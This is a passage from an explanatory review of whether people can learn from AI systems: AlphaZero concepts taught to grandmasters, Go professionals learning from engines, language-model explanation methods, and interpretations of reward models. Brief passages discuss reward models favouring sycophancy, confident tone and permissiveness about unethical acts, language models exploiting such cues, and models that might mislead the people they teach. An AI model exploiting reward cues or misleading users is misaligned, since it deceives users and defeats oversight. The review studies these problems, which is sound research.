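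In the most uniform set of results that fits the published totals, two concepts lose one puzzle each, three stay the same, three gain one and five gain two. The squared differences from the average add up to 15.7. Dividing by 12 (one less than the number of concepts) gives a variance of 1.31, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 1.14. Dividing that by √13 gives a standard error of 0.32. Any less uniform set of results would have a larger standard error.

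With a standard error of 0.12, the gain would be seven standard errors above zero, so luck would be a very unlikely explanation. With 0.32, it is 2.7 standard errors above zero, and p is again about 0.02. The paper's main text doesn't define its 0.12 figure, and the preprint doesn't report it. The researchers may have given the square of the standard error by mistake, since 0.35² is 0.12. Outsiders can't check this, because the researchers withheld the individual answers to protect the players' privacy.

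### Were some concepts harder to learn?

Schut and colleagues conclude that people could learn most of the concepts because players improved on eight of them. The preprint also discusses one concept that a grandmaster did not learn. But four puzzles before and four after are too few to tell which concepts a player learned.

Suppose teaching worked equally well for every concept, raising the chance of solving a puzzle from 25% to 47%. Because of luck, scores would still rise on only 8.1 of the 13 concepts on average, stay the same on 3.0 and fall on 1.9. The actual numbers were eight, three and two, so the results give no reason to think that some concepts were easier to learn than others.

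The success with the queen-sacrifice concept is just as uncertain. Even if teaching had no effect and the players had a 36% chance of solving any puzzle (their average over both phases), about one concept in 13 would go from no correct answers to two or more. The evidence that the players improved comes from all the concepts together, so it can't show that any particular one was learnable.

The scores don't need a special explanation, although Schut and colleagues may be right to suggest that some concepts are harder to teach, or that a player sometimes overthought a puzzle.

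### Other reasons for a higher score

Even if the improvement wasn't luck, the players may have learned something other than the concepts. The study had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games before taking the same test. Some of the weaker network's improvement had been general, and the same may be true of the grandmasters' improvement.

One general lesson the grandmasters could have learned is that AlphaZero often plays odd moves. Suppose a player sees three reasonable moves in each puzzle, and AlphaZero's choice is always one of the two less natural ones. A player who rejects the natural move and guesses between the other two will be right half the time without understanding any concept. The grandmasters did about that well after teaching.

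Schut and colleagues acknowledge that teaching may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves. They argue that players at this level already look for such moves routinely, so they should be harder to prime than weaker players. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The players may have considered the counterintuitive moves in the first phase and rejected them, and seeing a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions could then have made them trust such moves more.

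A simple way to tell priming from concept learning would be to teach each player one set of concepts, then test them on puzzles for those concepts and for others. Priming should help about equally with both, whereas learning a concept should help mainly with its own puzzles. An even more direct test would be to ask the players to sort new positions by concept. Someone who has learned what a group of puzzles has in common should recognise another one, even if they can't calculate the right move.

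Another problem is that the study scored answers by agreement with AlphaZero, whose choice isn't always the only good move or the best practical one, as in the Ruy Lopez and the queen ending discussed earlier. A player who gets better at predicting AlphaZero's choices may have learned its habits as well as better chess.

This scoring also ignores how bad a wrong answer is. If AlphaZero's move has an expected result of +0.30, a player who chooses a move worth +0.28 gets zero, the same as a player who chooses a losing move. If a strong independent program evaluated every answer, the researchers could report how much each player's moves improved and give credit for equally good alternatives.

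### How much do the players' comments show?

The grandmasters liked the puzzles. They called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and said some were new to them or felt unnatural. One described a position as very complicated and hard to understand. These comments are good evidence that AlphaZero's moves surprised experts and made sense to them afterwards, but weaker evidence that the players could use the ideas in new positions.

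A chess experiment with ordinary players shows how far people's opinions of a lesson can differ from what they learned. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, recruited online workers to solve simple puzzles about forks and pins. When a worker made a mistake in practice, a program recommended the right move. One group got no explanation for the recommendation. A second group got an empty explanation, such as "this move is the most advantageous", and a third was told something useful, such as that the move forks the king and rook with a pawn. The workers then tried test puzzles without help.

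The researchers scored each attempt by speed and number of moves, with higher scores for quick solutions with few mistakes:

| Explanation in practice | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

Workers given useful explanations did significantly better on the test than workers given empty ones. Yet the two groups' ratings of the program and its explanations didn't differ significantly, and by their own account they had learned about equally well.

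The group with useful explanations barely improved between practice and test, but this was a good result because the other groups got worse once the help stopped. In the grandmaster study, scores went up, but without a comparison group, nobody knows how they would have changed without AlphaZero's lines.

Shymanski and colleagues' results only partly matched their predictions, because the group with useful explanations didn't do significantly better than the group with none. The researchers also excluded 163 of 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes, so the remaining workers may not be typical of each group. Grandmasters are better judges of a chess idea than these workers, but they too might appreciate a solution without being able to solve the next problem.

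### Missing concepts or weaker calculation?

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether the grandmasters were missing concepts. Strong players often know the relevant idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they overlook an important move later in the line. Weighing ideas against each other can also be harder than finding them. The 9.Bg5 puzzle fits this explanation well. Provoking a pawn move to create a weakness is an old idea, and the hard part is seeing that White can give up the queen four moves later.

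Calculation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the grandmasters improved on new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions, and nobody gets much better at calculating by studying 12 or 16 examples. The improvement suggests that they learned something about which moves deserve attention. They may have learned a concept, or only that odd moves are worth considering.

Concepts and calculation are also hard to separate. A player can't calculate every line, so concepts help decide which to examine. A player who has learned that a pawn on h6 can make a queen sacrifice work may keep calculating after the queen is lost and find the win, while one who hasn't will stop there. Researchers could test how much each matters by showing players the position after the sacrifice and asking who is better. A player who judges it correctly but missed 9.Bg5 probably had trouble finding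 or calculating the line, not judging where it led.

Schut and colleagues offer two other explanations, which they call speculation, for the differences between human and AlphaZero play. The first is that people and AlphaZero tend to give weight to different concepts in a position. People learn early to protect their pieces, keep their king safe and attack where their forces already are. AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more easily from one side of the board to the other. Its solution to the b-pawn puzzle depends on breaking the natural rule of leaving the pawns in front of the king alone.

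This explanation suggests that AlphaZero's lessons are often about when to ignore a familiar rule, rather than ideas that people lack altogether. The published examples support that reading, since grandmasters already know about weakened kings, sacrifices and regrouping. The result would still fit the researchers' broad definition of superhuman knowledge, but it would be misleading to say that the players learned "new concepts".

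*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* notes that the study used only standard chess. Repeating it with shuffled starting pieces, as in Chess960, could help test the first explanation. Players have fewer habits to rely on in unfamiliar positions, so if their expectations hold them back, the gap between their choices and AlphaZero's should shrink. This would require a version of AlphaZero trained on shuffled starting positions, since otherwise the positions would be unfamiliar to the program too.

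The researchers' second explanation is that AlphaZero was trained for a different goal from the one people pursue. It learned to get the best result against itself, whereas people play opponents who get tired, run short of time and make mistakes. People may therefore prefer a move that sets difficult problems to one that is objectively slightly better. In such cases, the grandmaster's preference isn't a mistake, and copying AlphaZero might even worsen their tournament results.

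### What a better study would need

Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and say that drawing statistical conclusions will take a larger study. They also describe the work with the grandmasters as a "preliminary human study" in the abstract on their research group's website. That description is fair and fits the data better than the paper's claims that the gain is statistically significant and that the study showed machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest human level.

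A larger study could also test whether the lessons last. The three phases end with one set of test puzzles, and the researchers did not test the players again later or measure whether they used the ideas in their own games. The researchers suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. This could help with puzzles like 9.Bg5, where a player needs to see both why AlphaZero's move works and what is wrong with the natural one.

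The main obstacle is finding enough players. Suppose half of the improvement was general, so that scores would rise from 25% to 36% on untrained concepts and to 47% on trained ones. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 310 answers of each kind, or 26 players who each attempt 12 test puzzles on trained concepts and 12 on untrained ones. There aren't 26 current and former world champions available for such a study, but there are well over a thousand grandmasters, so recruiting enough players should be feasible if weaker grandmasters can learn the concepts too.

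Other researchers can't extract the concepts in exactly the same way, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. But Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles from the human experiment, so another team could repeat the teaching without AlphaZero. The team could show half the players AlphaZero's lines for the relevant concept and the other half lines for an unrelated concept, then give both groups the same new puzzles and have a modern chess program evaluate their answers.

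## Can an engine's ideas be learned without opening the network?

Professional Go players improved after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, even though they had no extracted concepts to study. They had the records of its games and, from 2017, open-source programs that would evaluate any position they entered. Extracting concepts from activations takes a lot of work, so it is worthwhile only if people can learn something from it that they can't learn by studying an engine's moves or by asking a language model to describe them.

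### What Go professionals learned

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured the improvement using 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after KataGo's own choice, then subtracted the difference in percentage points from 100. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the professional's 52%, the professional's move scores 97. Scores hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

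Players also began to depart from known move sequences earlier in the game. In each game, the researchers found the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before AlphaGo, these new moves scored an average of 0.61 points lower than other moves. After AlphaGo, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.10 points.

Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of this improvement. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% also got better. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games no longer follow any recorded sequence by move 21. So did replies to opponents who had just departed from the line KataGo recommended. The players must have learned something they could apply to new positions.

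Military service in South Korea provided a control group for testing whether Go programs caused players to improve, which a before-and-after comparison alone can't show. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, some of whom had no access to Go programs while in the army. Players with access improved significantly after the open-source program Leela Zero came out in October 2017, while those without access didn't.

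Professional Go players improved very little in the year and a half between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, when they could study AlphaGo's moves but had no comparable program of their own. With Leela Zero, they could see the win probability of each candidate move and the predicted continuation. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI's "reasoning processes", not just its actions.

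Calling this information "reasoning" overstates it, because it is the output of a search and reveals nothing about the network's activations. The essayist Karlsson doubts the explanation altogether. Leela Zero may instead have helped because players could use it to analyze their own games, whereas AlphaGo's published games covered only the positions that arose in them. Both explanations imply that the professionals needed more than a collection of brilliant moves.

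Some of what players learned was probably imitation. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, looked at the first eight moves in each corner of the board, where players have traditionally followed standard patterns. The most popular pattern of the AI era was almost unknown before 2017 but soon appeared in 18.7% of all corners. The chance that two randomly chosen corners followed the same pattern rose from about 0.5% to 5%. This is compatible with the increase in new moves, because a whole-board sequence can be new even if each corner follows a popular pattern.

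The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those initiated by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because the programs don't explain their choices, only the best players know enough to understand those choices. Another possible explanation is that the strongest players spend more time with the programs and copy them more.

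### A change that began before AlphaGo

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines how the style of professional play changed between 1980 and 2026. It measures "tension", the number of unresolved, interconnected conflicts on the board.

The calculation starts with KataGo's forecast of who will end up controlling each point. It treats every connected group of stones and every disputed area as a unit, adds a stone at a random empty point, and records how the forecast changes for each unit. After many repetitions, two units get a strong link if their forecasts tend to shift together, in the same or opposite directions. A link's strength also depends on how close the units are, how large the disputed areas are and how many empty points each group touches.

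The tension is λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. If the only link is between two groups and has strength 0.5, λ₁ is 0.5. If three groups are all linked to one another at that strength, λ₁ is 1. When tension is high, one move can affect several fights at once.

Tension was roughly level from 1980 to 2007, then began to rise around 2008. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and settled above its pre-2008 level, slightly below Leela Zero's. Greater skill alone doesn't explain the rise, since among amateurs, stronger players' games have less tension. Beginners create a lot of it by fighting in tight clusters.

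Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise in tension to learning from AI, but it began in 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory, so AlphaGo can't have started it. They point out that early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone date from around 2008, though professionals had little reason to imitate programs much weaker than themselves. A change in fashion, or in the mix of players and tournaments in the sample, seems at least as likely to have started the trend, and AlphaGo may then have accelerated it. The straight line the researchers fitted to the data (p = 0.002) is good evidence that tension increased over the whole period, but it doesn't identify the cause.

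*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) describes a similar history. In records of human games from the past 300 years, the players' moves match those of a program like AlphaGo Zero more and more often, with a steep increase from 2017. Professional play seems to have been moving slowly toward the engines' style before strong engines existed to learn from. But by Shin and colleagues' measure, the quality of moves hardly improved until 2016, so the early change in style brought little benefit.

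### From games to rules of thumb

Chess players have also learned from AlphaZero's games. In *Game Changer*, Sadler and Regan described its "march of the rook's pawn". When the opponent has castled kingside, AlphaZero often advances its h-pawn to h6, where it takes away one of the king's escape squares. Sadler and Regan found this useful lesson by reading games, and any club player can understand it. But the lesson describes a habit without explaining when the advance is worth the time it takes.

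Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tried to automate this kind of work and tie it to particular moves. Their method, BinProp (short for "binary properties"), uses a language model to write descriptions and a chess engine to check them. It first builds a library of properties, which they call motifs:

1. Take 200,000 positions from strong human games. In half of them, the player to move is ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns in the engine's evaluation, and in the other half, behind by the same amount.
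2. Ask a language model to write a short program that answers yes or no for any position, such as "the player to move is ahead in material".
3. Run the program on all the positions. A material lead is present in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. Discard any motif with a difference of one point or less.
4. Check for duplicates. If more than 70% of the winning positions with the new motif also have an existing one, keep only the motif with the larger difference.
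5. Tell the language model what happened, and repeat until it has made 100 proposals.

To explain why one move is better than another, BinProp has Stockfish play several continuations after each. It then looks for motifs that are present after the better move and absent after the worse one. A motif's fit is the lower of two shares, the share of positions after the better move that contain it and the share of positions after the worse move that don't. BinProp multiplies the fit by the difference from step 3, picks the motifs with the highest products, and has a language model turn them into sentences.

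This ranking favours common ideas. A material lead with a fit of 50% scores 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28. A rare motif found in 5% of winning positions and no losing ones scores at most 0.05, even if it fits the move perfectly.

### Do the explanations generalise?

Press and Golubev tested BinProp on 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps a modest advantage and the alternative loses it. For each position, they gave the method four examples of what happens after each move, then checked its motifs on 24 unseen positions. Eight of these follow the better move, eight follow the worse one, and eight are "nearby negatives", which begin like the good continuations but include a later mistake that loses the advantage.

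A motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies. Suppose the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true in every position after the better move and false in every position after the worse one. If the pawn is still on d6 in all the nearby negatives, the motif scores zero, because it doesn't track the advantage.

The researchers ran the test on eight language models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. As a baseline, they showed each model the same examples and asked it directly for three motifs.

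| Model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |

BinProp helped all eight models in both games. When asked directly, the models often picked out incidental details. For example, one of Opus 5's motifs required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook.

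The absolute scores are less impressive, since all of those in the table are below what random guessing would average. A rule that answered yes or no at random for every position would average about 35%, because it would be right about half the time in each group of eight, and the lowest of the three group results is usually somewhat below half. Real properties do worse because the test positions resemble one another. For example, "White has a queen" will often be true in all 24 positions, which makes it wrong about every negative.

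BinProp's gains might therefore come partly from motifs that vary more from position to position, whether or not they are more insightful. Press and Golubev have some evidence against this. They drew random sets of ten motifs, built a simple evaluation function from each set, and checked how often it agreed with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better. Functions built from sets with higher generalisation scores agreed more often (a correlation of 0.66), so the score seems to reflect useful chess knowledge.

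Fifteen titled players, none of them grandmasters, also compared BinProp's explanations with the direct ones. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%. The interval includes 50%, so the players may have had no real preference. Two players who judged the same pair of explanations agreed only 63% of the time.

The study also did not test whether the explanations helped anyone play better, and the earlier experiment with online workers suggests that people's opinions are a poor guide to that.

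### A good description may not be the engine's reason

Even a perfect generalisation score wouldn't show why Stockfish chose a move. Suppose Stockfish prefers a move because it wins a pawn several turns later, and the move also leaves Black's knight with no safe squares. The idea "Black's knight has no safe squares" could be right about all 24 test positions without playing any part in the engine's evaluation. Press and Golubev make clear that their score measures how well an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

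This hardly matters to a player, who can use any idea that reliably identifies good positions, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust the engine in an unusual position. If the evaluation actually depends on the pawn, it may be wrong in a position where the pawn is worthless, and someone relying on a description in terms of the knight would have no reason to expect the error.

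BinProp is also unlikely to find concepts that people lack. The language models learned about chess largely from human writing, and the 200,000 positions came from human games. Many of the 192 motifs they found are familiar, such as a material lead or having two bishops against one. A few are more unusual, such as one from Opus 5 that compares the share of each side's legal moves that risk losing the piece that moves. Chess teachers wouldn't calculate this, but most would recognise it as a measure of how easily a player can go wrong.

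### New words for machine concepts

BinProp assumes that existing words, or at least short programs, can express what an engine has learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this is often a mistake, because people and machines categorize the world differently. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model. The name suggests that the neuron represents what people mean by sentiment, but the model's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out. Hewitt and colleagues would give that concept a new label, such as "sentiment_M", as a reminder to investigate the difference.

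They also propose a way to create such words inside a language model. A model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a new word with a new embedding, e, and put it in requests such as "Give me a response you think is [new word]". For each request, x, they supply a response that has the intended property, y⁺, and one that doesn't, y⁻. They then look for the embedding that solves:

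minimise over e the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

The loss, L, is lower when the model is more likely to produce y⁺ and less likely to produce y⁻. Training changes only e, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a new word to stand for a model's own idea of a good response. Gemma, a small language model from Google, wrote several responses to each request and scored them itself. The highest-scoring response became the positive training example (y⁺) and the lowest became the negative one (y⁻). When the researchers then used the new word to ask for "extremely" good responses, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for "extremely not" good ones, the average was 3.2, although they had never trained the word with "not". The responses give some idea of Gemma's preferences. A highly rated recipe was effusive,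 while in response to the opposite request Gemma refused to give a recipe.

This is a neat way to get examples of a model's preferences, but the difference is modest. The comparison is also between the word and its opposite, so it doesn't show that the word makes responses better than usual by Gemma's judgment.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if a long enough description could express any concept. They say people would struggle to discuss houses if they had to describe one every time, and that words can combine in ways that long descriptions can't. That is a good argument for naming a concept once people understand it, but, as the researchers acknowledge, naming it doesn't help people understand it in the first place.

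### Asking the model what its word means

In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can explain its new words. They trained words for seven simple properties, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, and measured how much each word closed the gap between Gemma's ordinary responses and the training examples. Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The word for that property closed 98% of the gap, bringing answers down to about two sentences. On average, the seven words closed 92% of the gap.

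They then asked Gemma what each word meant. It had never seen any of them described, but it said its "wrong answer" word meant a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. To check the descriptions, the researchers replaced each word in the request with its description and measured the effect again. Full descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average. The single-word synonyms Gemma gave most often closed only 25%.

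Some of the synonyms that worked make no sense to people. One suggested synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack", and asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. A description can therefore pass the test by working on a model, even if it means nothing to a human reader.

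People already understood all seven properties. A later experiment came closer to a machine concept by training a new word for responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% of the time when it was given five examples instead. But a person can know that the word works without knowing what makes Gemini assign a response a higher probability.

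### A model as tutor

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) suggests closing that gap through conversation. In this approach, called agentic interpretability, a language model keeps track of what a person understands and adapts its explanations to fit. The paper's chess example is a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. This system might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduce a concept under a label such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles just beyond the player's current ability.

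The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts couldn't ask why the natural move failed, and nobody adjusted the puzzles to their mistakes. Kim and colleagues would also test players by asking them which new positions contain the concept and comparing their answers with the machine's.

No experiment has yet tested this proposal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often lack access to the reasons for their behavior. They hope that a person's questions could help the person and the model work out those reasons, but a model without that access could also give a fluent, wrong explanation. The difficulty is greater with the real AlphaZero, which can't use language. A separate language model would have to explain AlphaZero's moves from outside, and its explanations might be no closer to AlphaZero's reasons than BinProp's are to Stockfish's.

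### What access to activations adds

Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's activations to find concepts, but the four grandmasters they taught saw only positions and lines of play, much as Go professionals did with Leela Zero. The activations determined which puzzles were grouped together. If those groups reflect real concepts, a player could learn from a dozen puzzles what might otherwise take months of study. Nobody has tested this by comparing the groups with those that a method like BinProp would produce. The evidence that people learn from engines' outputs alone is much stronger than the evidence from the four grandmasters.

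Press and Golubev made one direct comparison between a method that opens the network and one that doesn't. Concept-Guided Chess Commentary, an earlier system, uses probes for 21 concepts in Leela Chess Zero's network to guide a language model's explanations. With Fable 5 as the language model, it scored 5.1% on their test, against 29.6% for BinProp. This is weak evidence about extraction, since the probes cover only named concepts. The test also favours BinProp, which produces yes-or-no programs from the start, while the older system's commentary had to be translated into code and could lose information in the process.

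A stronger reason to look inside is that a search through activations can find a pattern that nobody thought to describe. BinProp can test only what a language model proposes, and a new word captures only the contrast in the examples that someone has chosen. (Training a new word also requires access to the model's parameters, even though nobody has to interpret them.)

Researchers can also use activations to test what causes a network's moves, which they cannot do by studying its games. For the new concepts from AlphaZero, though, this advantage is still theoretical.

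Checking causes matters most if a model might mislead the people it is teaching. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation alone is then a poor safeguard and that methods that examine the network may be better. They also suggest combining the two by questioning a model while changing its activations. Researchers could then compare its explanation of each change with what the change did.

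## Have preferences been read out of learned reward models?

Language models get much of their behaviour from reward models, so developers have a practical reason to find out what reward models favour. Reward models are also more like a research-value model than a chess network is, because they score written text and learn from people's judgments. Since 2025, several teams have put reward models' preferences into words. Some describe the comparisons a model learned from, others the choices it makes, and others the calculation that produces its scores, and a description can be right about one of these but wrong about another.

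### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The training data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one a person (or another model) chose. The reward model is usually a language model with its last stage replaced, so that it outputs a single score, r, instead of probabilities for the next word. To relate scores to choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives in this form:

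P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The two research proposals in the earlier example scored 0.7 and 0.4, a difference of 0.3, so the formula gives a 57% chance that a reviewer would choose the first. The loss is −ln of the probability of the reviewer's choice, which is 0.55 if the reviewer chose the first proposal and 0.85 if they chose the second. Training then raises the chosen proposal's score relative to the other's, and the adjustment is larger when the choice was less probable.

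Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 10.7 and 10.4 would give the same 57%, so a reward score has no meaning by itself, unlike AlphaZero's value, which predicts the game's result.

The training data also don't include the reasons for each choice, so any feature that tends to appear in the chosen responses can raise the score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several such cues, including length, confident wording and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). If developers correct only for length, a language model trained on the scores may exploit another cue.

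### What the training data reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven collections of human comparisons for these cues without specifying them in advance. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one list from the other in each pair, and trained sparse autoencoders on the differences. Each autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair.

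A language model then described each feature after seeing five pairs in which it was strongly active. To check a description, another language model used it to label 300 new pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if the labels correlated significantly with its activity. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
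|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

When the researchers read the pairs behind the last result, they found that sustainability usually had little to do with what the user had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators in that dataset described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The description of the feature was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it why people voted as they did.

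The features predicted people's choices with a score of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A conventional reward model scored 0.766. Averaged across the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the conventional model's improvement over chance. That figure depends on the features' exact numerical activity, so someone working only from the verbal descriptions would probably do worse.

Some annotators had written down reasons for their choices, which the method did not use. At least one active feature matched the stated reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. As a stronger check, Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly showed people voting against refusals, then trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would get 25%. The refusal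 feature had therefore identified data that affect what a reward model learns.

The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, because correctness might dominate the choices on those questions and the numerical representation they used was unlikely to capture it. Their results therefore cover taste, tone and values much better than technical judgment.

### Putting a model's choices into words

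A reward model can learn something different from what its training data seem to reward, so other researchers have studied the choices of trained reward models. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI calls ARGO. One language model writes rubrics (lists of grading criteria), and another uses each rubric to judge pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning favours the rubrics that bring the judge's probabilities closest to the reward model's.

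The researchers applied ARGO to a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. One of the best rubrics put relevance and concrete output ahead of accuracy. According to that rubric, the reward model also seemed to favour a confident tone and answers that accept the user's premise. A reward model trained on experts' preferences gave more weight to accuracy. Another, trained to compare web pages, favoured a page with an attractive layout but broken buttons.

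With the rubrics for the model of ordinary users' preferences, the judge made the same choice as the reward model in about 76% of new pairs. The 50% expected from guessing is too low a baseline, because a capable language model will often agree with a reward model without any rubric. If the judge agreed 70% of the time without the rubrics (an invented figure), they would have added only six percentage points. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns more generally that a language model asked to predict another model's output from an explanation can do so without using the explanation.

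Editing the responses is a more direct test. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain individual choices. It sees two responses, knows which one scored higher, and lists features that might account for the difference. An editing model then adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The researchers used the explanations that passed to train the explainer further. For one of their three reward models, the results were:

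| Source of explanations | Passed both edits | Judge identified the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 36% | 75% |
| Trained explainer (best version) | 48% | 92% |

Across the three reward models, between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' explanations passed. The rest were plausible but failed, although some may have failed because the edits changed more than they should have.

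The explainer had access to which response had won, so the last column doesn't truly measure prediction. If the explanation mentions any feature that only the winner has, the judge can identify the winner, whether or not that feature affected the score. This is probably why explanations from the fixed list did so well in the last column even though only about a fifth of them passed both edits.

He and colleagues used 50 pairs to identify six possible biases in one reward model, including padding, polished wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. For example, changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" makes a response sound more expert without adding anything. They then trained the model to ignore such changes, which raised its score on a test of resistance to superficial tricks from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training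 on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding the biases.

### What does "90% of reward behaviour" mean?

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, report a much higher figure. Their method, Obj-Disco, examines how a language model's responses change as the model trains against a reward model. It looks for responses whose rewards are poorly explained by the current list of objectives, then prompts another language model to propose an objective that would explain them better. It keeps the proposed objective if several language models can use its description to score responses consistently and those scores follow a predictable trend during training.

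For a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness, one run of Obj-Disco produced three objectives: clear and specific practical advice (with a weight of 0.35), longer answers (0.27), and more permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08). Obj-Disco found an undesirable objective in 20 of 34 runs, so a single run could easily miss a problem. A language model asked to list objectives from a sample of responses never found an undesirable objective.

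The researchers say that their objectives capture over 90% of reward behaviour. To get this figure, they trained a new language model on the discovered objectives, measured how much reward it earned from the original reward model, and divided that by what a language model trained on the original rewards earned. This ratio doesn't measure the share of the reward model's choices that the objectives capture. It also depends on where zero is on the reward scale, which the Bradley–Terry formula leaves arbitrary. If the two language models earn rewards of 1 and 2, the ratio is 50%. Adding 10 to every score changes no preference but raises the ratio to 11/12, or 92%.

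The test with people is easier to interpret. Participants saw a response from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four alternatives. They picked the response from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the next best method. The objectives clearly captured something about the original model's behavior, but the resemblance was far from complete.

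### Reading the calculation

To learn how a reward model reaches its scores, researchers have to look at its activations. *SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to a trained reward model to find features related to safety. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead built the autoencoder into a new reward model, called SARM, so that every score is a weighted sum of features:

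r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

Each z measures how active a feature is, and each w is a weight learned from human comparisons. Under the paper's settings, at most 192 of the largest version's 65,536 features are active for any response. GPT-4o described the features based on the texts that activated them. A feature for calculations and programming had a positive weight, and one for harmful advice had a negative weight.

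Some of these labels describe their features only loosely. The published examples for a feature called "ethical considerations" include a polite line inviting further questions. In *SparseRM* (2025), a similar reward model tested on truthfulness, only four of the ten most prominent features directly concerned whether a statement was correct.

Zhang and colleagues checked one safety feature by changing its weight. Scores for safe answers to safety questions rose, while other scores hardly moved. The formula guaranteed the rise, since a larger weight on an active feature must change the sum, so the small effect on other scores is the informative result. They don't report how much of SARM's scores is explained by features with clear descriptions. SARM scored 73.6 on a standard test, against 71.8 for a larger conventional model, which shows that a readable design needn't be less accurate.

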